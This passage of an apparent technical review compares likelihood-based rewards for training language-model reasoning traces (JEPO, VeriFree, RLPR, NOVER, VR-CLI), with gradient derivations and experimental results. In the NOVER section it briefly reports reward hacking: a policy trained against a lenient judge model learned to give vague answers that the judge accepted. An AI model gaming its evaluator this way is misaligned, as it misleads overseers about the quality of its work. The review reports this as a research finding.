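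JEPO's second form narrows the gap by sampling more traces. It draws n traces and takes the logarithm after averaging their probabilities:

L⁽ⁿ⁾ = E[ log (1/n) Σ_i p(a | x, z_i) ]

With n = 1, this bound equals the original one. As n grows, it never decreases, and it approaches log P(a | x). For the two traces with answer likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.001, the bound rises from −3.51 with one sample to −2.15 with two and −1.21 with four, while log P(a | x) is −0.80.

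The multi-sample form also changes how much a failed trace counts. Suppose that in a group of four, one trace gives the reference answer a probability of 0.9 and the other three give it 0.001. Comparing each log-probability with the average of the others gives the good trace an advantage of 6.80 and each bad one −2.27. JEPO instead compares the logarithm of the group's average probability with the same quantity computed without the trace in question, which gives advantages of 5.42 and −0.29. The penalty for a failure shrinks from a third of the reward for the success to about a nineteenth, because the successful trace keeps the group's average high whether or not a failed one is included.

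### The two-term gradient

When one model is both policy and scorer, changing its weights changes the traces it writes and also the probability it gives the answer after each trace. The product rule separates the two effects. For any reward R(z) that depends on the weights,

∇ Σ_z π(z | x) R(z) = Σ_z R(z) ∇π(z | x) + Σ_z π(z | x) ∇R(z)

Since ∇π equals π · ∇ log π, both sums are averages over the policy's own traces. Substituting the log-probability reward gives

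E_z[ log π(a | x, z) · ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(a | x, z) ]

The first term is the policy gradient, and the second is ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answer, with the trace in the context. If the trace were empty, only the second term would remain. The weight on the second term is a design choice. Tang and colleagues found that a weight between 0 and 0.01 suited short answers, while longer ones needed about 1.

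The second term can raise the reward even if the traces do not improve, because it trains the model to predict the answer after the traces it already writes. Zhou and colleagues consider this harmful when the trace is wrong. In their example, the trace ends with "a total of 7 apples" but the reference answer is 6. The fine-tuning term still trains the model, at full weight, to write 6 after that trace, and they suspect this teaches the model to ignore its own conclusions.

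Their own reward, the plain probability, avoids this. The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the answer term becomes π(a | x, z) · ∇ log π(a | x, z). If the apples trace gives the answer 6 a probability of 0.001, the answer term gets a thousandth of its full weight. The multi-sample form of JEPO has a similar safeguard, which this comparison leaves out. Differentiating the logarithm of the group average weights each trace by its share of the group's total probability. In the group of four above, the good trace gets 99.7 per cent of the fine-tuning weight. If all four traces are bad, however, the shares still add up to 1, so the model trains on the answer at full weight.

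RLPR and NOVER leave out the second term. They treat the reward as a fixed number and apply it to everything the policy wrote, including its final answer. If the policy writes a trace that makes the reference answer likely but then samples a wrong answer, the high reward reinforces both the trace and the wrong answer.

### When the scorer is frozen

Training does not update a frozen scorer's weights, so the second term disappears. The policy can then raise its reward only by writing traces that make the reference answer more probable under that scorer. This makes a rising reward easier to interpret, because the scorer cannot have learned the style of the reference answers during training.

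Tang and colleagues object that Gurung and Lapata's reward, which uses a frozen scorer, supplies only the first part of the gradient and so only partially optimises the marginal likelihood. This objection matters more if the trained model must also write the answers than if it only asks questions or makes plans for another model.

The scorer can also be a separate model that trains alongside the policy. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model writes reasoning about a set of candidate responses, and another scores the responses to predict a known ranking. The bound is the same, but the first model receives the policy-gradient term of its gradient and the second receives the supervised term. *NOVER* (2025) takes an approach between freezing the scorer and sharing it with the policy. Every 100 steps, its scorer moves a tenth of the way towards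 the current policy, to limit the mismatch that can build up between a policy and a frozen scorer.

### Comparing the formulas

*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts most of these rewards into one framework. Each reward is a function of c₁, …, c_T, the probabilities of the T tokens in the reference answer. The choice of function also determines how strongly the second gradient term trains each token. The table applies the formulas to a 50-token reference answer when a better trace raises every token's probability from 0.80 to 0.85.

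| Reward | Formula | At 0.80 | At 0.85 | Change | Training weight per token at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Σ log c_i | −11.16 | −8.13 | +3.03 | 1 |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ log c_i | −0.223 | −0.163 | +0.061 | 0.02 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | Π c_i | 0.000014 | 0.000296 | +0.0003 | 0.000014 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | (1/T) Σ c_i | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | 0.016, if used |
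| Rank of perplexity (NOVER) | order within the group | perplexity 1.25 | perplexity 1.18 | one or more places | none |

The better trace makes the whole answer about 21 times more probable, yet the probability reward rises by only 0.0003. This is a serious problem for long answers, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues find that training with this reward fails on them. Yu and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues applied it to reference answers shorter than seven tokens. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which would enlarge the difference between two such traces to a normal size, while RLOO leaves it tiny. Even under GRPO, the trace with the highest probability would usually dominate its group, because probabilities of long answers differ by large factors.

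For short answers, the probability reward equals the average reward that an exact-match checker would give after the same trace. Suppose the model, after a given trace, would write the reference answer with a probability of 0.4. The checker would give a reward of 1 in 40 per cent of samples and 0 in the rest, while the probability reward is always 0.4. Because the probability reward removes the randomness from sampling the answer, its gradient estimate never has a higher variance than the checker's, as Zhou and colleagues prove. Tang and colleagues prove the same for groups of traces with a leave-one-out baseline.

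The equivalence fails when a checker accepts several strings. Training with a checker that treats 8/5 and 1.6 as equal optimises the total probability of all acceptable forms, whereas the probability reward counts only the form in the dataset. Tang and colleagues point out that computing the total would require listing every acceptable answer, which would take a lot of computation and may be impossible.

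Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them because they consider the product too sensitive to harmless differences in wording. If the first of three tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.05 while the others stay at 0.7 and 0.9, the product increases fivefold, but the mean rises only from 0.537 to 0.550.

Because of that tolerance, small gains on many routine tokens can count as much as a large gain on the decisive one. Suppose 49 of the 50 tokens are routine, with a probability of 0.95 each, and one is a decisive number. A trace that lifts the number from 0.01 to 0.50 raises the mean token probability by 0.0098. A trace that lifts every routine token from 0.95 to 0.96 raises it by the same amount. The log-probability reward rises by 3.9 nats for the first trace and 0.5 for the second. Wang, Liu and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, and warn that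 easy tokens can dominate the average so that even empty traces score well. They propose weighting each token by how improbable it was without a trace. This favours the decisive number, but also any unusual synonym, since both start with a low probability.

NOVER ranks the traces in each group by perplexity. In one version, which NOVER recommends for questions with an objectively correct answer, only the best trace earns a reward. In the other, four traces earn 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. NOVER uses ranks because the size of the perplexity gains varied so much between samples that training became unstable. For the same reference answer, probability, log-probability and average log-probability would all produce the same ranks. Perplexity would too if NOVER did not also adjust it for the length of the trace. Ranks discard the size of each difference, so after normalisation the four traces always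 get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the best one solved the problem or all four differ only by noise.

### Hedging and hard questions

A policy and scorer that gave the reference answer a probability of 1 would maximise both the log-probability and the plain probability. When they can't achieve this, the two rewards can rank policies differently. The table compares the policy from the earlier example, whose two traces give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001, with a cautious policy whose traces both give 0.1.

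| Average reward | Traces at 0.9 and 0.001 | Both traces at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Log-probability | −3.51 | −2.30 |
| JEPO with two samples | −2.15 | −2.30 |
| JEPO with four samples | −1.21 | −2.30 |
| Logarithm of the average probability | −0.80 | −2.30 |

The first policy would produce the reference answer more than four times as often as the cautious policy, and the probability reward ranks it higher. The log-probability reward ranks the cautious policy higher, because one trace that nearly rules out the answer lowers the expected reward by more than a good trace can raise it. This order would flip if the bad trace gave the reference answer a probability of just over 1.1 per cent. The preference for hedging comes from the loose bound, since the true marginal log-probability ranks the first policy higher, as does JEPO with only two samples.

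A second kind of hedging comes from the logarithmic scoring rule, which favours honest probabilities. Suppose four diets are equally likely. If a trace makes an unfounded guess and the scorer gives one diet 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the average log-probability is −3.46, compared with −1.39 if the trace leaves each at 0.25. The average probability is 0.25 in both cases, so the probability reward does not discourage the guess. If one diet were slightly more common than the others, the probability reward would be highest for complete certainty about that one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe the same effect in models trained on log-probability, which leave some probability on every plausible answer and avoid being confidently wrong.

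Taking the logarithm also gives hard questions more weight. By the chain rule,

∇ log P = ∇P / P

A question the model gets right 1 per cent of the time therefore has its gradient multiplied by 100, while one it gets right half the time has its gradient doubled. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expands this gradient using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

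∇ log P = ∇ pass@1 + ½ ∇ pass@2 + ⅓ ∇ pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning on a right-or-wrong reward optimises only the first term. The later terms matter most when success is rare, since they reward the model for finding the answer at least once in many attempts. The expansion holds for the true marginal, and the single-sample log-probability reward only loosely shares its emphasis on rare success, because it rewards every doubling of the probability equally, however low the starting point.

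### When the score without the trace cancels

Subtracting the score without the trace usually has no effect on group-relative advantages, and the proof is short. Let s_i be the score of trace i and b the score without a trace, which is the same for all n traces of a prompt. The average gain is then the average score minus b, so

(s_i − b) − (s̄ − b) = s_i − s̄

Subtracting b also leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so GRPO gives identical advantages with or without the subtraction. The same holds for RLOO, because b cancels when RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other traces.

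NOVER extends this to Gurung and Lapata's percentage fall in perplexity, which shifts all rewards in the group by one constant and multiplies them by another. GRPO removes both, since dividing by the standard deviation cancels any positive multiplier, so NOVER skips the percentage calculation. RLOO removes only the shift, so a prompt with a high starting perplexity would have smaller updates. By the same reasoning, dividing the log-probability by the answer's length makes no difference under GRPO but changes the weight of each prompt under RLOO. The exception is JEPO's multi-sample bound, which averages probabilities before taking the logarithm. Tang and colleagues report that this bound works poorly on proofs if they divide by the answer's length.

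Even without group comparisons, b has no effect on the first gradient term on average. The probabilities of all traces sum to 1, so the average of ∇ log π(z | x) is zero, and multiplying it by a constant still gives zero. When the policy is also the scorer, differentiating b in the second term could let the model increase its gain by getting worse at answering without a trace. Treating b as a fixed number in the update prevents this.

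The subtraction does matter if the designer replaces negative gains with zero, as Wang, Liu and colleagues do before normalising. The four traces for the robe question had gains of 3, 1, 0 and −1 bits and advantages of 2.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75. With clipping, the gains become 3, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become 2, 0, −1 and −1 before division by the standard deviation. The harmful trace now gets the same penalty as the useless one, and the trace that gained 1 bit is no longer reinforced. If all four traces had done worse than no trace, all the clipped rewards would be zero and the prompt would contribute nothing to training, whereas unclipped gains would still favour the least harmful trace.

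Clipping also affects which prompts are filtered out. Yu and colleagues drop prompts whose rewards have a low standard deviation, using a threshold that follows a moving average during training. Subtracting b alone would not change which prompts they drop. But they also clip gains to between 0 and 1, so if every trace for a prompt scores below b, all its rewards become 0 and the prompt is dropped.

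Comparisons across prompts are another case. Suppose each prompt in a batch has only one trace, and the algorithm subtracts the batch average. On an easy prompt, a useless trace leaves the log-probability at −0.1. On the 50-token prompt, a good trace raises it from −11.2 to −8.1. The raw scores put the useless trace 4 nats above average and the good one 4 below. Scoring by gain reverses the order, because the useless trace gains 0 and the good one gains about 3 nats. Over many samples, the raw scores would still push the policy in the right direction, since every trace on the easy prompt gets the same bonus, but the updates would be much noisier.

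Turn-level credit breaks the cancellation for a different reason. Each turn's gain is its score minus the previous turn's score, and after the first turn the subtracted score differs between traces. Suppose searches A and B both start at −3 and end at −1, but A makes its progress on the first turn and B on the second. As whole traces, they have the same reward and an advantage of zero. On the second turn, A gains 0 and B gains 2.

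Whether this changes what training optimises depends on how the algorithm credits later turns. If it credits each turn with its own gain plus all later gains, without discounting, the total is the final score minus the score just before that turn. That earlier score is already fixed when the policy chooses its next question, so subtracting it has no effect on average, and the policy still maximises the final score. If the algorithm credits each turn with only its own gain, training favours the question that raises the score most immediately, even if a different one would have made the next question far more informative.

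## Training experiments on reasoning traces

Kwiatkowski and colleagues made the broadest comparison of likelihood rewards for reasoning. They trained two small instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, on four datasets. Two have short mathematical answers that a program can check: MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000. The other two have long answers and about 50,000 training examples each. Alpaca pairs general instructions with responses, and NuminaProof contains proofs written in prose.

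The experiments compared seven training methods. Plain fine-tuning teaches the model to give the reference answer straight after the question, with no reasoning trace. Checker training is reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The other five use likelihood rewards: the probability of the whole reference answer (as in VeriFree), the mean token probability (as in RLPR), the log-probability, the average log-probability per token, and JEPO's multi-sample bound.

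### Short mathematical answers

The table gives the results on MATH with 32 traces per question. Greedy success is the share of problems the model solves when it always picks the most likely next token. Sampled success is the share it solves when it draws each token at random according to its probability. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the reference answer after one of its own traces.

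| Training | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, perplexity | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.9 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Checker | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.0 |
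| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.3 | 56.1 | 42.5 | 1.6 |

With greedy decoding, every likelihood reward did slightly better than the checker on MATH. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that this holds generally for groups of 32, but Qwen on DeepScaleR is an exception, with the checker at 38.3, log-probability at 37.9 and its per-token average at 38.1. The largest lead over the checker was with Llama on DeepScaleR, where log-probability reached 32.4 and the checker 28.6. With only four traces per question, the checker beat every likelihood reward on MATH except JEPO with Llama. Each figure averages two training runs, so treating the rewards as equal on greedy success is safer than ranking them.

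The checker in this experiment accepted only exact matches, in both training and testing, so it lacked the usual advantage of accepting 1.6 for 8/5. The probability reward and the checker are equivalent under an exact match and, as that would predict, both reached a sampled success rate of 41.4 per cent with Llama.

Log-probability training did much worse when the model sampled its answers, trailing the checker by 6.7 points with Llama on MATH and by 12.8 with Qwen on DeepScaleR. The logarithm encourages hedging, which would produce this pattern. Greedy decoding still finds the correct answer whenever it is the most likely one, but sampling sometimes picks a plausible alternative.

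The methods rank in nearly the opposite order on perplexity. With Qwen on DeepScaleR, checker training raised greedy success from 14.0 to 38.3 per cent but also raised perplexity from 13.1 to 34.9. When the trained model was wrong, it gave the reference answer almost no probability. Part of the difference between rewards comes from variation between traces, because one bad trace can make the reference answer look very improbable. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues averaged the answer's probability over 32 traces, the gap between the probability and log-probability rewards with Llama on MATH shrank by almost half, from 1.18 to 0.64 nats per token.

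Models given log-probability training also predicted the reference answers better than models given plain fine-tuning, with a perplexity of 2.2 against 2.6 for Llama. Fine-tuning trains directly for low perplexity but uses no trace, so the lower perplexity is good evidence that the traces helped. The fine-tuned models also solved fewer problems than the untrained ones, which supports the same conclusion.

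JEPO's multi-sample bound should reduce hedging, and the results fit that prediction. With four traces per question, JEPO's sampled success was 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than the simple log-probability reward's in all four pairings of model and mathematics dataset. Greedy success was similar for the two, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues decided that JEPO's extra complexity was not worthwhile in their setting. It might be worthwhile for a developer who needs the model to sample its answers.

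Tang and colleagues had already tested JEPO on MATH with the larger Llama 3.1 8B and 70B models. Their checker was less strict because it used the algebra program SymPy to recognise equivalent expressions. The 8B model trained with JEPO scored lower than the checker-trained one on the training problems but about the same on new problems. Tang and colleagues suspect that the checker-trained model had overfitted. The 70B model trained with JEPO scored about 70 per cent on the test set, modestly higher than the checker-trained one, with roughly the same computation. In their ablations, increasing the number of traces in the bound from one to eight improved accuracy for a given amount of drift from the original model.

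Tang and colleagues' single-trace version, which is the plain log-probability reward, did worse than the checker. Kwiatkowski and colleagues think this was because answers were sampled at random during testing, which their own results show puts log-probability training at a disadvantage.

### Long answers

For long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only how well the trained models predicted the reference text. They used four traces per prompt. The table gives the perplexities.

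| Model and dataset | No training | Plain fine-tuning | Log-probability | JEPO | Mean token probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.05 | 3.62 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 3.27 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.59 | 4.84 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 2.45 | 2.46 | 3.66 |

Training with the probability reward did not improve the models on proofs, and it made Llama worse on Alpaca. Mean token probability also omits the logarithm but worked almost as well as log-probability, so the probability reward fails because it multiplies the token probabilities together.

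Log-probability training matched fine-tuning almost exactly because the reasoning traces shrank to a few tokens early in training, which in effect turned the method into fine-tuning. These results show that the reward does no harm on long answers, but they give no evidence that reasoning helped.

Tang and colleagues got a better result from JEPO on a similar collection of proofs. At both 8B and 70B, models trained with JEPO predicted unseen proofs better than models given plain fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data, and their performance levelled off at a better value. The measurement slightly favours fine-tuning, because the log-probability for a fine-tuned model is exact, with no trace to average over, whereas the figure for JEPO is a lower bound from four traces. JEPO's true lead may therefore be larger. However, Tang and colleagues did not have any proofs graded,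 which they considered too unreliable in 2025, so the experiment doesn't show whether better prediction of existing proofs leads to better new ones.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues also ran JEPO and found no gain over fine-tuning, so the algorithm itself cannot explain the disagreement. They attribute it to computation, because Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. This is plausible because, at the start of training, the 3B models predicted the reference answer better without a trace before it. A short run therefore mostly rewards removing the trace, and useful reasoning may take much longer to develop. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to skip this stage by first fine-tuning a model to answer after its own traces. The traces then stayed longer, but perplexity still only matched that of fine-tuning within their compute budget.

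The compute explanation is still untested, because no experiment has given a 3B model the longer training schedule. Model size is another possible explanation, since the models that improved on fine-tuning were 8B and 70B.

JEPO's success on proofs also depended on the second, fine-tuning term of its gradient. When Tang and colleagues reduced the weight of this term to 0.01 in the 70B model, learning slowed sharply, and removing it made performance level off at a worse value. On MATH, a small weight worked better. They suggest that a trace for a short problem contains nearly everything needed for the answer, while a trace for a proof is only an outline, so the model still has to learn how to write the proof.

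### Answers that a checker can only partly cover

Many real datasets fall between these extremes. Tang and colleagues also trained 70B models on about 22,000 mathematics questions from the Numina collection. They estimated that SymPy could not verify at least 40 per cent of the answers, for instance because some were whole logical statements. In testing, they counted an answer as correct if SymPy accepted it or if a 70B judge model accepted it in at least three of five votes.

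By this measure, JEPO, with its likelihood reward, improved faster than checker training and finished slightly ahead, especially on the questions SymPy could not verify. On SymPy's score alone, checker training improved slightly faster, as expected, since SymPy also provided its reward.

Tang and colleagues then combined the two methods. For each question, the hybrid used the checker's reward if at least one sampled answer passed, and JEPO if none did. It did about as well as the checker on SymPy's score and about as well as JEPO on the broader one. This design is practical for mixed data because it uses the likelihood reward only when the checker's signal is zero for the whole group.

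Checker training also raised accuracy on questions that SymPy could not verify, so some of what the model learned from verifiable questions carried over. But the training did not improve the log-probability of the reference answers in the test set. SymPy accepts many forms of an answer, so the model may have become better at giving correct answers without becoming more likely to give them in the form used in the dataset.

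### General reasoning questions

Yu and colleagues tested RLPR by training Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 questions from subjects such as physics, chemistry and business, after removing the mathematics questions and the easiest of the rest. The table gives average accuracy on four general benchmarks, and on all seven benchmarks when three in mathematics are added.

| Training | Four general benchmarks | All seven |
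|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 40.9 |
| VeriFree, rerun by Yu and colleagues | 52.6 | 49.4 |
| Verifier model | 54.8 | 52.0 |
| Rule-based checker | 54.7 | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 56.1 | 53.6 |

Training with the rule-based checker is the closest comparison because it used the same questions. RLPR scored only 1.0 point higher on Qwen and 0.7 on Gemma 2 2B, but 3.8 higher on Llama 3.1 8B (42.3 versus 38.5). The checker was at a disadvantage on this data because rules often reject correct answers to general questions when the wording differs.

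Another comparison separates the effect of the data from that of the reward. On TheoremQA, a benchmark of science problems that require theorems, a checker-trained model scored 50.3 after training on mathematics alone and 52.2 after training on the general questions. Replacing the checker with RLPR's reward raised the score to 55.4. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the corresponding scores were 50.6, 54.9 and 56.5. Most of the gain came from the new reward on TheoremQA and from the new data on Minerva.

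Adding RLPR's reward to a good existing checker had mixed effects. When Yu and colleagues combined the two on mathematical training data, the TheoremQA score rose from 44.8 to 48.8, but the Minerva score fell from 50.0 to 49.0.

Their ablations removed one component at a time:

| Version of RLPR | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| No subtraction of the score without a trace | 52.7 | 54.1 |
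| No filtering of prompts with similar rewards | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Sequence likelihood instead of mean token probability | 33.5 | 34.2 |

Subtracting the reference answer's score without a trace appears to add 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva, although subtracting a constant should not change group-relative advantages. The likely explanation is that Yu and colleagues also clip the difference to between 0 and 1. Suppose the reference answer scores 0.6 without a trace, and 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 with four different traces. Without the subtraction, the advantages are −0.175, −0.075, 0.025 and 0.225, so training slightly reinforces the third trace even though it was worse than no reasoning. With the subtraction and the clip, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, and only the fourth trace has a positive advantage.

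The filter adds to this effect by dropping questions on which every trace did harm. A run that subtracted the score without clipping it would test this explanation, because it should perform no better than a run without the subtraction if the explanation is right. The gains are also modest. A gain of 2.7 points is about 20 of the 747 questions in this version of TheoremQA, and the table gives one score per version with no spread across training runs.

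Training with sequence likelihood as the reward left the model scoring below the untrained one, which had 41.4 on TheoremQA and 37.6 on Minerva. It is a little unclear which version of the reward failed. Yu and colleagues define sequence likelihood with a root that adjusts for the answer's length, but they also say that a tenfold change in one token's probability changes the reward tenfold, which is true only of the plain product of the token probabilities. A failure of the plain product would be less surprising, because it also failed on long answers in the experiments with 3B models.

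Zhou and colleagues trained VeriFree, which uses the plain product, on about 61,000 general questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. Their baseline used a verifier model with 1.5 billion parameters to compare each answer with the reference. They report accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to engineering, and SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines.

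| Qwen3 model | MMLU-Pro: untrained | Verifier model | VeriFree | SuperGPQA: untrained | Verifier model | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree did at least as well as training with a verifier in nearly every case, without keeping a second model in memory. Its margins over the verifier are much smaller than its gains over the untrained models, so the main result is that it performs about as well with less memory. Zhou and colleagues used multiple-choice questions for these tests because they are easy to grade. The tests don't measure how well the models write free-form answers, which is what training without a verifier is meant to improve.

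A model trained without any mathematics questions still improved on mathematics benchmarks. Yu and colleagues found the same with RLPR, so models seem to learn some general reasoning habits from the reward as well as subject knowledge.

In an ablation on the 1.7B model, comparing each trace with the others in its group raised the MMLU-Pro score by more than 3 points. Zhou and colleagues also tested how much counting only one form of each answer hurts training. They collected several equivalent correct answers for each problem in a mathematics dataset and trained on the enlarged set, which helped only slightly. A single reference therefore seems to be enough for short mathematical answers, but longer answers can vary in many more ways.

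### Free-form tasks beyond science

*NOVER* tested its reward on a wider range of tasks: three sets of general reasoning questions, stories that teach autistic children about social situations, two tests of social and emotional understanding, and translation. It trained the base versions of Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B on each task separately, mostly with about 2,000 examples or fewer, and compared the results with plain fine-tuning on the same data. A judge model graded the open-ended answers.

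| Average accuracy over seven tasks | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 28.2 | 31.1 |
| Untrained, with a prompt to reason | 27.6 | 34.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 30.5 | 38.9 |
| NOVER | 39.4 | 47.3 |

NOVER beat fine-tuning on every task at both model sizes, by widely varying margins. On General Thought, a set of reasoning questions, the 3B model scored 60.3 with NOVER and 36.2 with fine-tuning. On EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding with 128 test questions, NOVER led by 1.6 points, or two questions.

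NOVER's large lead on General Thought is partly due to a weak baseline. Fine-tuning taught the 3B model to answer without reasoning, which lowered its score from 43.1 to 36.2, whereas prompting the untrained model to reason raised its score to 48.9. NOVER's lead over the prompted model was about 11 points, compared with 24 over the fine-tuned one. NOVER also rewards correct formatting and short, effective traces, so not all of the improvement is due to the likelihood reward.

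Fine-tuning did better than NOVER on FANToM, where the right response was often to refuse. FANToM asks what a character in a conversation thinks about something, and some questions concern a part of the conversation that the character missed. With the 7B model, fine-tuning reached 29.7 per cent and NOVER 23.4. The pretrained model rarely refused such questions, so reinforcement learning had few refusals to reward. NOVER also omits the gradient term that trains the model on the reference answer, which would have shown it how to refuse. Some direct training on examples is probably necessary for behaviour that the model almost never produces by itself.

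*NOVER* also compared its reward with verifier models on WebInstruct, one of the three reasoning sets. With the 7B model, training with NOVER's reward led to a score of 36.6, and training with a specially trained verifier led to 30.0. A lenient judge model led to only 3.8 because the policy learned to give vague answers that the judge accepted. A stricter prompt for the judge raised this to 21.6, still below the 29.2 that the untrained model scored when prompted to reason. Verifiers did much worse here than in the experiments of Yu and colleagues or Zhou and colleagues, so these results are better evidence of how easily a judge can fail than of how well a good one performs.

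In one experiment, the trace was a story. The model wrote a story and then assessed it, and the reward depended on how well the story predicted an assessment based on the writing guidelines. Training required no example stories. Accuracy on the story task rose from 50.8 with the standard method to 64.4, and human annotators preferred the new stories on every guideline. But Qwen's instruction-tuned 7B model scored 67.7 on the same task without this training.

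### Planning the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata tested whether the reward could improve fiction and had people judge the results. In their method, VR-CLI, the policy writes a plan for the next chapter of a novel. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B, scores the plan and writes a new chapter from it.

Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in or after 2024, to reduce the chance that the model had already seen them, and kept four for testing. The policy received a sketch of the whole story, a summary so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter, and a short synopsis of the next. Its plan therefore had to add useful detail to an outline it already had. In early tests, the untrained model's plans made the real chapter 0.06 per cent harder to predict on average. To give the policy something to learn from, they awarded half the full reward for an improvement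 of 0.05 per cent.

People who worked in creative writing compared pairs of chapters written with different methods. The table gives the estimated probability that they would prefer the chapter from the trained planner.

| Compared with | Overall | Plot | Characters | Creativity | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 76.5% | 52.9% | 46.7% | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| Plan from the untrained model | 64.7% | 62.5% | 61.5% | 70.6% | 58.8% |
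| Plain fine-tuning | 90.0% | 89.5% | 89.5% | 84.2% | 88.9% |

The comparison with the untrained planner is the most informative, because it isolates the effect of training, but its result is also the least certain. Each comparison used only 20 pairs with one judgement each, and 64.7 per cent would correspond to 11 wins in 17 untied pairs. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in six. The 90 per cent win rate against the fine-tuned model is statistically much stronger, but that model was trained on only 22 books and often repeated itself, so it was a weak baseline.

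The trained planner did better than writing without a plan on creativity and language, but had almost no advantage on plot or characters. This is surprising for a method that trains plans, although the synopsis already supplied much of the plot. With a 3B model, the overall benefit was smaller, and annotators preferred the untrained planner's chapters for creativity and language. In early tests, annotators almost always preferred the real chapters to any model's version.

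Training increased the average improvement in perplexity from 0.68 to 1.68 per cent for science fiction and from −0.33 to 0.60 per cent for historical fiction. These gains are much smaller than the 16 per cent fall in perplexity that Llama 3B achieved on NuminaProof through fine-tuning alone. The comparison is rough because the texts and models differ, but it suggests why long answers are difficult when the policy is also the scorer. Unlike a frozen scorer, such a policy can learn the usual style of the reference answers, which improves perplexity much more, and more easily, than better reasoning does.

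Even with a frozen scorer, a plan can earn reward for generic statements such as "the chapter is interesting". *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) addresses this by adding a penalty to VR-CLI, based on how likely the plan makes a random chapter from another book. A plan would then earn much reward only if it made the right chapter more likely without doing the same for other chapters.

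### Conflicting rankings

The experiments give conflicting results about which likelihood reward is best. Yu and colleagues found that mean token probability beat VeriFree's plain probability by 4.2 points. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the opposite when their models sampled answers, with plain probability ahead by 3 to 8 points on both mathematics datasets and with both models. Both groups tested with random sampling at the same temperature, so those settings don't explain the conflict.

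Answer length probably explains much of this. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the rewards on short mathematical answers, where the plain probability works well. Yu and colleagues also trained RLPR on longer answers, which VeriFree's seven-token limit excluded. The mean token probability also differed between the two comparisons, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the gradient term that trains the answer and RLPR leaves it out. Plain probability is therefore a reasonable reward only when the answers are short.

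Comparisons of VeriFree with a verifier model also disagree. VeriFree scored 2.6 points lower in Yu and colleagues' table but matched or beat the verifier in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, even though both used the same 1.5B verifier. Zhou and colleagues' result is more reliable as a comparison of rewards, because they trained both versions themselves with nearly the same settings. Yu and colleagues compared their rerun of VeriFree with a model that another group had trained, and VeriFree is sensitive to prompt wording.

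Better benchmark scores after training are also only weak evidence that the reward identified the better traces. Yang and colleagues distinguish a policy's capability from the fidelity of the feedback that trained it, and a policy can improve even when the feedback is poor. For example, TTRL, a baseline in Yu and colleagues' table, uses no reference answers and rewards the model for agreeing with the majority of its own samples. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on the four general benchmarks from 44.9 to 50.5, half of RLPR's gain.

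## Training experiments on asking, searching and reading

Experiments on asking and searching test whether the likelihood reward can teach a model to gather information, which the reasoning experiments could not show. Most found improvements, in models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but several gains are small or come from a single training setup.

### Asking about preferences

STaR-GATE (2024) was an early test. Andukuri and colleagues wanted Mistral 7B Instruct to ask about a user's preferences before responding to everyday requests, such as how to prepare for a job interview. They took 550 requests from a public dataset and had GPT-4 invent 110 personas, such as June, who owns a small bistro in Brooklyn and loves indie music. GPT-4 also wrote a reference answer for each of 25,500 pairings of request and persona.

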